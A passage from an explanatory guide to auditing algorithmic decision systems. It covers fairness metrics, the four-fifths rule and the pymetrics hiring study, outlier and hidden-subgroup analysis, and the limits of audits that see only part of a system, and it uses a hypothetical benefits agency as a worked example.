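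The formula holds for the recorded base rates even if they are wrong. Suppose only 100 of group B's claims are actually wrongful, and investigators mislabelled another 100 as wrongful. If the model flags 60% of each set, its recorded precision is still 50%, but its true precision is 25%. An agency shouldn't use a difference in base rates to excuse a difference in false positive rates until someone has checked the labels.

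### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure depends partly on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone rated high risk receives a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. The difference between two groups' average penalties is then the difference between the longer and shorter penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk rating. Similarly, if a flag delays a payment by 30 days, the average delay for people with correct claims is 2 days in group A and 4.5 days in group B, so the false positive rate is the natural measure for the agency. When a high score brings extra help, as in the health-care programme, the main harm is to people the model misses, so the auditor should compare true positive rates.

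Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where they may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Calibration matters most when staff read the scores as probabilities. If a caseworker treats a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance, but the actual chance for one group is 25%, the caseworker will be too suspicious of that group.

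The available labels also limit which measures an auditor can use. Precision requires labels only for flagged claims, but the true positive rate also depends on how many unflagged claims are wrongful, which nobody has investigated. The false positive rate is easier to estimate if wrongful claims are rare. Suppose investigators check all 120 flagged minority claims and find 12 wrongful. If none of the other 680 are wrongful, the false positive rate is 13.7% and the true positive rate is 100%. If 40 are wrongful, the false positive rate rises only to 14.4%, but the true positive rate falls to 23%. An auditor who doesn't trust the labels at all can safely compare only the selection rates.

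An auditor can also compare similar people, such as minority and majority claimants with the same household size. This is reasonable if household size affects what a family may claim. Comparing claimants within the same district is harder to defend, because an agency that has always investigated one district more heavily could use the comparison to hide the resulting difference between groups.

The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results and report the others alongside it. The agency's scope statement set the threshold of concern at a false positive rate more than five percentage points higher in the minority group. The measured gap is 4.5 points, but its uncertainty interval extends to 7, so the auditor should report that the test was inconclusive.

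### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines that US employment regulators issued in 1978 include a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers.

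The rule covers hiring and promotion, so the agency would be using it only by analogy. The agency's impact ratio is 0.85/0.90, or 0.94, which passes easily even though the model flags minority claimants 1.5 times as often as others. The ratio is high because most people in both groups get the favourable outcome. With 10% of majority claims flagged, the model could flag up to 28% of minority claims and still pass. When the favourable outcome is rare, the rule is strict. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. An auditor should therefore report the ratio for both outcomes, flagged and unflagged, as well as the difference in percentage points.

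The ratio also ignores sample size. If an employer has 50 applicants from each of two groups, and everyone has the same 50% chance of selection, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The two-proportion z-test checks whether chance could explain a difference:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, and s is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups' true rates are equal, z is between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. At the agency, s is 0.896, the denominator is 0.01125, and z is 0.05/0.01125, or about 4.4. If the model's underlying flag rate were the same for both groups, a gap this large would occur about once in 100,000 samples.

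Unlike the ratio, the z-test gives the same strength of evidence whether the auditor counts flagged or unflagged claims. But a large sample can make a trivial gap statistically significant, so neither test is enough on its own. The z-test also treats every claim as independent, so if one household files several claims, the auditor should count that household once or adjust the calculation.

### Four million job applications

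Bommasani, Bana and three colleagues applied both tests to 4,197,168 job applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened them all, and it shared its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

Applicants to these jobs play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. The study treats a recommendation as selection because positions attract an average of 2,404 applications, so employers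 rarely look further at anyone who isn't recommended.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these four groups' impact ratios is 0.90, for Black applicants, and the researchers found no racial group with a ratio below 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar aggregate results, and a separate company-funded audit had found that seven pymetrics models were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact.

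Bommasani and Bana then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 for the comparison of Black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

Some of the 136 are probably false alarms, because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works like this:

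1. Calculate a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last one in the list that is no larger than its rank divided by m, times 0.05.
4. Count that result and all those before it as significant.

With 772 tests, for example, the 80th smallest p-value would have to be about 0.005 or less. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less. These are the results after the correction:

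| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The share of applications is higher partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, much larger than a borderline failure of the four-fifths rule would produce. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose these positions for their large gaps.

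Correcting for multiple tests is not always appropriate. Bommasani and Bana note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for law enforcement, since a regulator can choose to investigate a particular employer. An employer that tests only one position, chosen in advance, has nothing to correct for.

### What the study leaves open

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and some employers did not allow pymetrics to collect it. The researchers expect their figures to be too low as a result, because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race and had to leave out positions with too few reports. This is convincing for the number of people and positions affected, but the *share* of positions affected could be too high or too low, since employers that allowed pymetrics to ask about race may differ from those that did not.

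Many of the jobs were also outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. A position can therefore fail the US test without US law applying to it.

The study doesn't show what caused the gaps. The models weren't given applicants' names or race. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games stands in for race, and added that the employees whose results trained the models may not have been very diverse. One game measures appetite for risk by having applicants inflate balloons, and poor people may have good reasons to be cautious. An auditor with the models could test these hypotheses by removing one game at a time and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

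The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't test whether the games predict job performance. It's therefore unknown whether any of the 82 models pick good employees despite the gap. The researchers also couldn't see whom the employers hired or tell whether a fairer model would have worked equally well.

They did find that the same individuals tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

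The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. However, the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak candidates would face repeated rejection even from unconnected employers, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. An audit of a single position can't detect repeated rejection.

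### Pooled and separate analysis

Combining positions can hide a gap that exists in some of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants recommended | 700 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 50% |
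| White applicants recommended | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 50% |

The combined impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for Black applicants to the finance job is 0.75. In the real data the gaps only partly cancelled out, and the combined ratio was 0.90.

Pooling positions can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single position. Suppose one job accepts 70% of applicants from every group and another accepts 30%. If 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the combined acceptance rates are 62% and 38%, a ratio of 0.61.

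Averaging results within broad job categories still hid adverse impact at pymetrics. When Bommasani and Bana averaged the ratios within each occupational group, the averages were above 0.8 for every race, except for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. Yet 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position, and note that official guidance for New York City's bias audits appears to merge data from different employers.

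Separate analysis can hide a gap between groups. Most minority claimants at the benefits agency live in one district. If the model flagged 18% of all claims there and 10% everywhere else, with no difference between groups inside any district, the overall rates would be close to the observed 15% and 10%. Testing each district separately would find no gap. The auditor should still treat the overall gap as a finding and use the district figures to explain it, because one agency runs one model for all these claimants, and they didn't choose a district the way an applicant chooses a job. Hiring is different because each position has its own applicants, and usually its own model and decision.

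For positions with few applicants, separate tests are unlikely to detect a difference between groups. The auditor can also calculate how many people from the group would have been selected for each position at that position's overall rate, compare this with the number actually selected, and add up the differences across positions. This uses all the data without comparing applicants for different jobs. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, so this method supplements the separate tests.

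### People who belong to two groups

Suppose half of the agency's claimants in both the minority and the majority are women. The model flags 80 of the 400 minority women (20%), 40 of the 400 minority men (10%), and 10% of both majority women and majority men. A comparison by sex alone gives 10.8% for women and 10% for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison by minority status alone gives 15% and 10%, as before, but doesn't show that the whole gap is between minority and majority women.

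In the pymetrics data, only 17 positions (1.8%) had adverse impact on women, and one had adverse impact on men. But 56 positions (8.5%) had adverse impact on Black women, and these received 44% of Black women's applications. For Black men, 71 positions (9.7%) had adverse impact, and these received 35% of Black men's applications. Bommasani and Bana conclude that the disparities were similar to those for race alone, whatever the applicant's gender.

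These percentages aren't fully comparable with the ones for race. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate among all the groups, and the more groups there are, the more likely one is to have a high rate by chance. White applicants had an average impact ratio of 0.96 when the researchers compared races, but White men had 0.92 and White women 0.91 when they compared combinations of race and gender. An auditor can avoid this effect by comparing every group with the same large reference group, chosen beforehand.

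The number of tests also rises quickly when groups are combined. Two sexes, two ethnic groups and three age bands make 12 combinations and 66 possible pairs, and many of the combinations will be too small to give a useful interval. The auditor should name a few combinations in the scope statement that raise a specific concern, test those, and label any other differences found as leads to check on new data.

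### Disparity and unlawful discrimination

An employer can fail the four-fifths test without having broken the law. Under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act that covers employment, it can defend the selection procedure as job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that passes the test may still have broken the law, since deliberately rejecting even one applicant because of race is illegal whatever the overall selection rates.

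The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. Federal policy has since changed. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the commission's interpretation of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who sue must, in its view, show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would cause less of it.

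The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII, and the National Law Review expects employers to remain exposed to claims from private plaintiffs and state regulators. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions are among the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying them to such systems.

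The arithmetic of the impact ratio and the z-test doesn't depend on any of this, so an auditor can keep using both. But the auditor should write "the impact ratio is 0.75" instead of "the tool violates the four-fifths rule", and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers and courts. The auditor can still collect evidence they will need, such as whether the score predicts job performance and whether a refitted model would narrow the gap.

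The EEOC has also proposed dropping the requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require such data, and that it can help employers defend themselves as well as help workers sue. An employer that stops collecting this data won't know its own impact ratios, and a later auditor will have to estimate them from applicants who agree to answer a survey.

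## What do outliers reveal?

The benefits agency's model wrongly flags 14.1% of minority claimants with correct claims and 9.5% of others, but these averages don't show which people it gets wrong or why. To find out, the auditor has to read individual files, starting with outliers because reading all 1,040 flagged claims would take too long. Outliers are cases far from the rest in their inputs, output, error or influence on the model. Each kind needs its own method, because a case can be extreme in one respect and ordinary in the others. For example, a family with a typical income and household size can still get a score of 0.9 for a correct claim.

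### Unusual inputs

One way to find unusual inputs is to measure how far each new claim is from the most similar training claims:

1. Subtract each field's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that income and household size are on the same scale. Count a yes-or-no field as 1 or 0.
2. Calculate the distance between two claims as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Two claims that differ by one standard deviation in income, two in household size and nothing else are √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 apart.
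3. Average each new claim's distances to its ten nearest training claims.
4. Do the same for the held-out claims, and review any new claim whose average is higher than 99% of theirs.

An isolation forest finds unusual claims without needing the fields to be on a common scale. The program draws 256 claims at random, picks a random field, and splits the claims at a random value between that field's lowest and highest. It repeats this on each part until every claim is alone, then starts again with a new sample, about 100 times in total. A claim from a household of 14 usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical claim takes many more. If h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate a claim, the claim's score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 claims. A claim isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76, and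 a typical claim scores about 0.5.

Neither method shows why a claim is unusual. The household of 14 could be a typing error for 4, two families at one address, or a real extended family, so somebody has to check the file. Both methods can also miss wrong values that look ordinary. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that distance-based methods find obvious outliers but are poor at detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take images, even when those differences make a model less accurate.

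### Unusual outputs

The auditor can examine extreme scores by reading the 50 claims with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Finding near-identical people with very different scores takes more work. The auditor measures the distance between claims using only the fields that should matter, such as income, rent and number of children, pairs each claim with its nearest neighbour, and ranks the pairs by the difference in their scores.

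Suppose two single parents match on all these fields but score 0.12 and 0.47. An auditor with only black-box access can copy the remaining fields from one claim to the other, one at a time, and resubmit the claim after each change. If the score jumps when the auditor changes the time at the current address, the model may be penalising people who have recently moved.

One such pair doesn't show how often this happens. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders write in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that comparisons between similar individuals can help explore specific cases but are hard to generalise to an audit of a whole system. The auditor would next compare the scores of all recent movers with those of similar people who haven't moved.

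### Large errors

The largest errors are the model's most confident mistakes. To find them, the auditor sorts the correct claims from the highest score down and the wrongful claims from the lowest score up. The second list is incomplete, because nobody knows which uninvestigated claims are wrongful.

Investigators found that 970 of the agency's 1,040 flagged claims were correct, and 108 of those 970 came from the minority group. A random selection of 50 correct claims would include about 6 from that group. The 50 correct claims with the highest scores include 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times.

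The auditor reads these 50 files alongside 50 correct claims with low scores, because a feature equally common in both sets can't explain the errors. Of the 50 high-scoring households, 32 have four or more adults, compared with about one in nine of all the correct claims the model flagged. These 32 include 17 of the 20 minority households. Perhaps extra adults in the training data often meant an undeclared wage, and the model now gives high scores to any large household. The auditor also asks a second investigator to judge the 50 high-scoring claims without seeing the first verdict, in case the model was right and the label was wrong.

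The auditor made this discovery without the 4,000 held-out claims, so they can be used to test it. Among their 3,600 correct claims, 90 come from households with four or more adults. The model flags 27 of these (30%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%), compared with 9.5% of the others. If 24% of minority claimants but only 2% of other claimants live in such households, that difference would explain the whole gap of about 4.5 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. The agency could then try recording each adult's income instead of just counting the adults.

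### Influential training cases

Some training records affect the model much more than others. The direct way to measure a record's influence is to remove it, refit the model and see how the scores change. Repeating this for all 16,000 training claims would take about four and a half hours at one second per refit, but this method would be impractical for a large neural network.

Influence functions estimate the change without refitting. They work for models that a program fits by minimising the average loss, where a case's loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. Removing case i changes the model's parameters, θ, by approximately

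Δθ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gᵢ

Here n is the number of training cases. The gradient gᵢ measures how fast the loss for case i changes as each parameter changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. A case has a lot of influence if its own loss changes quickly as certain parameters move, while the loss on the other cases rises little. To estimate the effect on a claimant's score, the auditor multiplies each parameter's change by the rate at which the score changes with that parameter, and adds up the results.

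Suppose a model has one parameter, the income it predicts for everyone, and the loss is half the squared error. The best prediction is then the average. Ten incomes have an average of 20, and one of them is 110. For that income, gᵢ is 20 − 110 = −90 and H is 1, so the formula estimates that removing that income lowers the average by 9. The average actually falls by 10. For simple models the estimate improves with more cases, but it can be poor for neural networks or when the auditor removes many cases together.

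A sensible approach is therefore to shortlist cases with the formula, then refit the model without them. The auditor should also try removing similar records together. If a clerk entered an odd claim twice, removing one copy may change little because the other has the same effect.

Auditors should check the label of an influential record, though it may be correct. Influential records can also reveal overfitting. Suppose four wrongful claims in the training data arrived on a 29 February. If removing them lowers the score of a new leap-day claim from 0.35 to 0.12, the model has learned a coincidental link between the date and wrongful claims.

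A few records can also affect the gap between groups. *DIVINE* (2021) reports that removing a small fraction of the training records, chosen for their effect on unfairness, often reduced measured unfairness significantly with only a minor loss of accuracy. Its main plot shows results on the training data, so a developer would need to confirm any improvement on held-out data. An auditor can use the same calculation to decide which records to read, without deleting any.

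### Hidden subgroups

The large households are a hidden subgroup, a set of similar cases that nobody had labelled as a group, and on which a model does badly despite good average results. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount, and whose members have as much in common as possible. It recommends searching for slices in held-out data, because a large model may make almost no mistakes on its training data.

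*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, which showed that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Patients without one hadn't been treated yet, so the model did worst on the people who most needed a diagnosis.

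Reading through a model's errors works only if the reader recognises the pattern. Alternatively, an expert can list important subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This method showed that a hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, the expert may not think of every subgroup.

A third approach is to have a program search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which assigns each case to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They applied it to the numbers the chest X-ray model computes internally, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Only 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a second data set, of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated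 the known subgroups.

Hidden subgroups can also explain differences between known groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a pneumothorax model performed differently for men and women, who also had chest drains at different rates. With drains made equally common in both sexes' test cases, the difference was no longer significant.

### Searching without group labels

Clustering can help when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a rule-based system that the Dutch education agency DUO used to choose which student grants to check. The rules gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and students living near their parents. The audit covered more than 250,000 students.

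Their program starts with all students in one cluster. It finds the cluster in which the chosen measure, here a high-risk classification, varies most and splits it in two. It repeats this a set number of times. The auditor then assigns each student in a separate part of the data to the nearest cluster centre, and uses those students to test whether the most unusual cluster really differs from the rest. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, reduces false alarms.

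The cluster with the highest bias contained more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15–18 or 25–50. This matched what an earlier audit had found about students with a non-European migration background, using totals from the national statistics office. But the clusters largely reflected the system's rules. They showed which students received more checks, and the auditors needed the national statistics to connect this with migration background.

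### How reliable are these searches?

An auditor who searches through many possible groups will always find some with bad results. Combining up to four of 30 yes-or-no conditions gives about 32,000 possible groups. Testing all of them at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 false alarms even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, measured this problem on tabular data. They split each data set into four equal parts to train the model, search for weak groups, test those groups and evaluate the results. To test a group, they drew 1,000 random sets of cases with the same size and share of positive labels, and counted how many had an AUC at least as low as the group's. They also corrected for the number of groups tested.

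A simple search looked only for the groups with the lowest AUC. A fuller version also favoured larger groups with a more even split of labels, and it chose a broad group over a narrower one within it unless the narrower group did clearly worse.

| Data set | Records | Simple search: groups that passed the test | Fuller search: groups that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 1 of 5 | 99 of 100 |
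| Adult | 48,842 | 0 of 5 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 0 of 5 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 0 of 5 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 41 |

Only one of the 25 groups found by the simple search passed the test. Those groups averaged fewer than 30 cases, so their poor results were mostly due to chance. When there were fewer than 2,500 cases to search, the test rejected almost every group. The benefits agency could search only 2,000 of its held-out claims if it kept the other 2,000 for testing, so it probably couldn't confirm much this way.

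Searches on images have found larger failures. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, clustered chest X-rays and found groups on which a model was less than 60% accurate, though it was about 90% accurate on most. Comparing patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, had not revealed failures this large. In a set of skin images, they found a group of 738 images on which accuracy was 5%. But the chest X-ray groups didn't correspond well to any recorded attribute, which makes it hard to work out what went wrong or whom to warn.

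People also make mistakes when they interpret the groups. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 15 computer science students looked at groups of photographs and described where an object-recognition model failed. The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on other photographs of the same object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The share was 35% when students had seen randomly chosen errors, 49% when they had seen groups from one search program and 73% when they had seen groups from another, Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors.

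Descriptions that fit most of a group's photographs were no more likely to be correct. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a program's group, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the programs' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the failures within a category, even if the model does well on the category as a whole. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

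Newer programs haven't removed these difficulties. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a search that produces groups in which most cases share a known failure, but researchers can check this only on data where the failures are already labelled. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training tends to remove irrelevant differences between images from a network's internal numbers, so clustering those numbers may miss the differences the search is meant to find.

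### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a full procedure for auditing medical AI by studying its errors. The auditor defines what the system is for, maps how it could fail, collects data and documents, tests the system, and decides what to do about the results. To set priorities, the auditor rates each possible failure, for example from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. The combined rating ranks the risks but doesn't show whether the system is safe.

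The testing stage has three parts:

- **Error analysis.** The auditor reads every available false positive and false negative, looking for common features and surprising mistakes. Cases that the system got right are useful for comparison.
- **Subgroup testing.** The auditor compares results by patient characteristics, such as age, and by features of the task, such as the scanner or type of fracture. Any group suggested by the error analysis also gets a test, which often requires new labels.
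- **Adversarial testing.** The auditor changes inputs or collects difficult cases to see how the system fails in the worst circumstances, much like a planned stress test. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, left–right markers and shoulder position could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

Their worked case is a hip-fracture model. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the model on 400 X-rays, half of them showing fractures. The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and made ten errors (2.5%). Comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing clearly abnormal.

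A radiologist then reviewed the errors and noticed several patients with abnormal bones or joints. The team searched all 400 images for similar cases and found six cases of either Paget's disease, which deforms bones, or severe deformities of the top of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on three of the six. It also missed a badly displaced fracture, which a human expert would be unlikely to miss.

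Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring such cases and possibly excluding deformed bones from the model's intended use if further data confirm the problem. They warn that excluding groups of patients could create a two-tier health system in which some people receive worse care.

### What was deleted, and from whom?

An auditor can find unusual cases only if they are still in the data. Developers often delete outliers before training, because a few wrong values can distort a model. But genuine records from a small group may also look unusual. *FairOD* (2020) explains that outlier detectors look for statistically rare cases, so they tend to pick out members of small social groups. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that what counts as mainstream behaviour may reflect the identity of the majority.

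Suppose the agency's developers delete the 2% of training records that are furthest from their neighbours:

| | Minority | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Records before deletion | 320 | 15,680 |
| Records deleted | 96 (30%) | 224 (1.4%) |
| Deleted records that were accurate | 90 | 150 |
| Share of accurate records kept | 71% | 99% |

The last row uses a measure from *Picket* (2020), the share of each group's clean records that remain after filtering, and assumes that all the remaining records are accurate. In tests on two demographic data sets, Picket's filter kept the difference between groups below five percentage points for most attributes, while some other filters favoured the majority for certain attributes. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined whether data problems are related to sex, race and age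 by studying the records that common error detectors flag in five data sets.

Deleting records can even make a model look fairer. If the developers remove a group entirely, no comparison will show that the model treats it badly. *Trusting Fair Data* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) therefore proposes that any method that removes records to improve fairness should keep every group represented and delete as little as possible. If the developers apply the same filter to the held-out data, they also remove the cases that could reveal the damage.

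Some outlying records should be removed. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports that removing outliers from the set of mistakes used to improve a text-classification model helped the worst-performing group in one data set. Some of these outliers were labelling errors, according to the paper, which may partly explain the improvement. If a clerk entered a household of 4 people as 14, the agency should correct the record, or delete it if nobody can establish the right number. If the household really has 14 people, the record should stay.

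The auditor should ask for the deletion rule, the number of records removed from each group, and a sample of the deleted files. Refitting the model with the accurate deleted records restored will show whether removing them made predictions worse for similar people. The auditor should also ask how the system handles such cases in use. The hip-fracture researchers excluded 18,981 of 69,344 images, or 27%, because those images showed metal implants. They reported this, and their system also excludes such images automatically in use, but patients with implants get no benefit from it.

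### From anecdotes to tests

A sceptic could object that individual cases are only anecdotes. Three errors among six patients is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 X-rays, at least three would land on six particular images about once in 5,000 times. But this calculation overstates the evidence, because the radiologist chose the category after seeing the errors.

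Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to doubt whether such findings are statistically reliable, but reply that the purpose is to discover possible failures, not to prove them. Liu and colleagues add that any pattern should be confirmed in a large enough sample. The reply is convincing only if somebody follows up in this way, because many plausible patterns turn out to be false, as Johnson and colleagues found.

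The follow-up can be fairly small when the suspected failure is large. Thirty new X-rays of abnormal bones would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 50% from one of 2.5%. At 2.5%, four or more errors would occur less than 1% of the time. If such bones are as common as in the original test, the team would need to check about 2,000 X-rays to find thirty.

A single outlier can prove that a system has a fault. If the agency's system accepts a negative income and returns a score, it lacks a necessary check. The auditor needs more cases only to find out how many people the fault has affected.

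## What is missed when an audit covers only part of the system?

The benefits agency's auditor found the system's three faults in different places. The auditor found the missing paper files by comparing the training data with the register of claimants, the letters to employers by asking staff when they fill in each field, and the trouble with large households by reading wrongly flagged claims. None of these checks would have found the other two faults. Many real audits cover only one part of a system, because a law or contract sets a narrow scope or because the auditor can't see the rest.

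### Training data without the model

Suppose the agency hands over only its 20,000 records. The auditor can count the minority claims, have investigators judge old files again, and notice that letters to employers are far more common in wrongful claims than in correct ones. But the auditor can't tell whether the finished model uses the letters or how often it flags minority claimants. From the same records, the developers might have fitted a model that gives every large household a high score and flags 14% of minority claimants with correct claims, or one that gives high scores only to large households with low declared incomes and flags 10%.

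*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes this variety of possible models as a general limit on data audits, and predicts that it will let developers get round most strict rules about training data. The paper still describes examining the data as useful, because it encourages developers to record where the data came from and how they cleaned it.

Access to the training procedure shows an auditor what objective the developers set for the model. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking of posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This spread emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't notice the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights earlier could have asked the company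 to justify them, but could not have used them to work out which posts people would see.

An auditor who sees only a model's architecture, meaning its structure without the fitted parameters, cannot calculate its outputs. When the social network X published the architecture of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but they could not calculate how the system would rank a particular post.

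| What the auditor sees | What it could reveal at the benefits agency | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing paper files, doubtful labels | Which claims the model flags |
| Training procedure | Whether developers chose inputs before splitting the records | How the finished model scores a claim |
| Architecture | Which inputs the model expects, and where the threshold comes in | How much each input counts |
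| Trained model, black-box access | The score for any claim the auditor submits | Who is missing from the data, and why the developers chose the label |
| Trained model with its parameters | How the model calculates each score | The same two things |

### The pymetrics code audit

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited the source code that pymetrics used to build its hiring models (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, but the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

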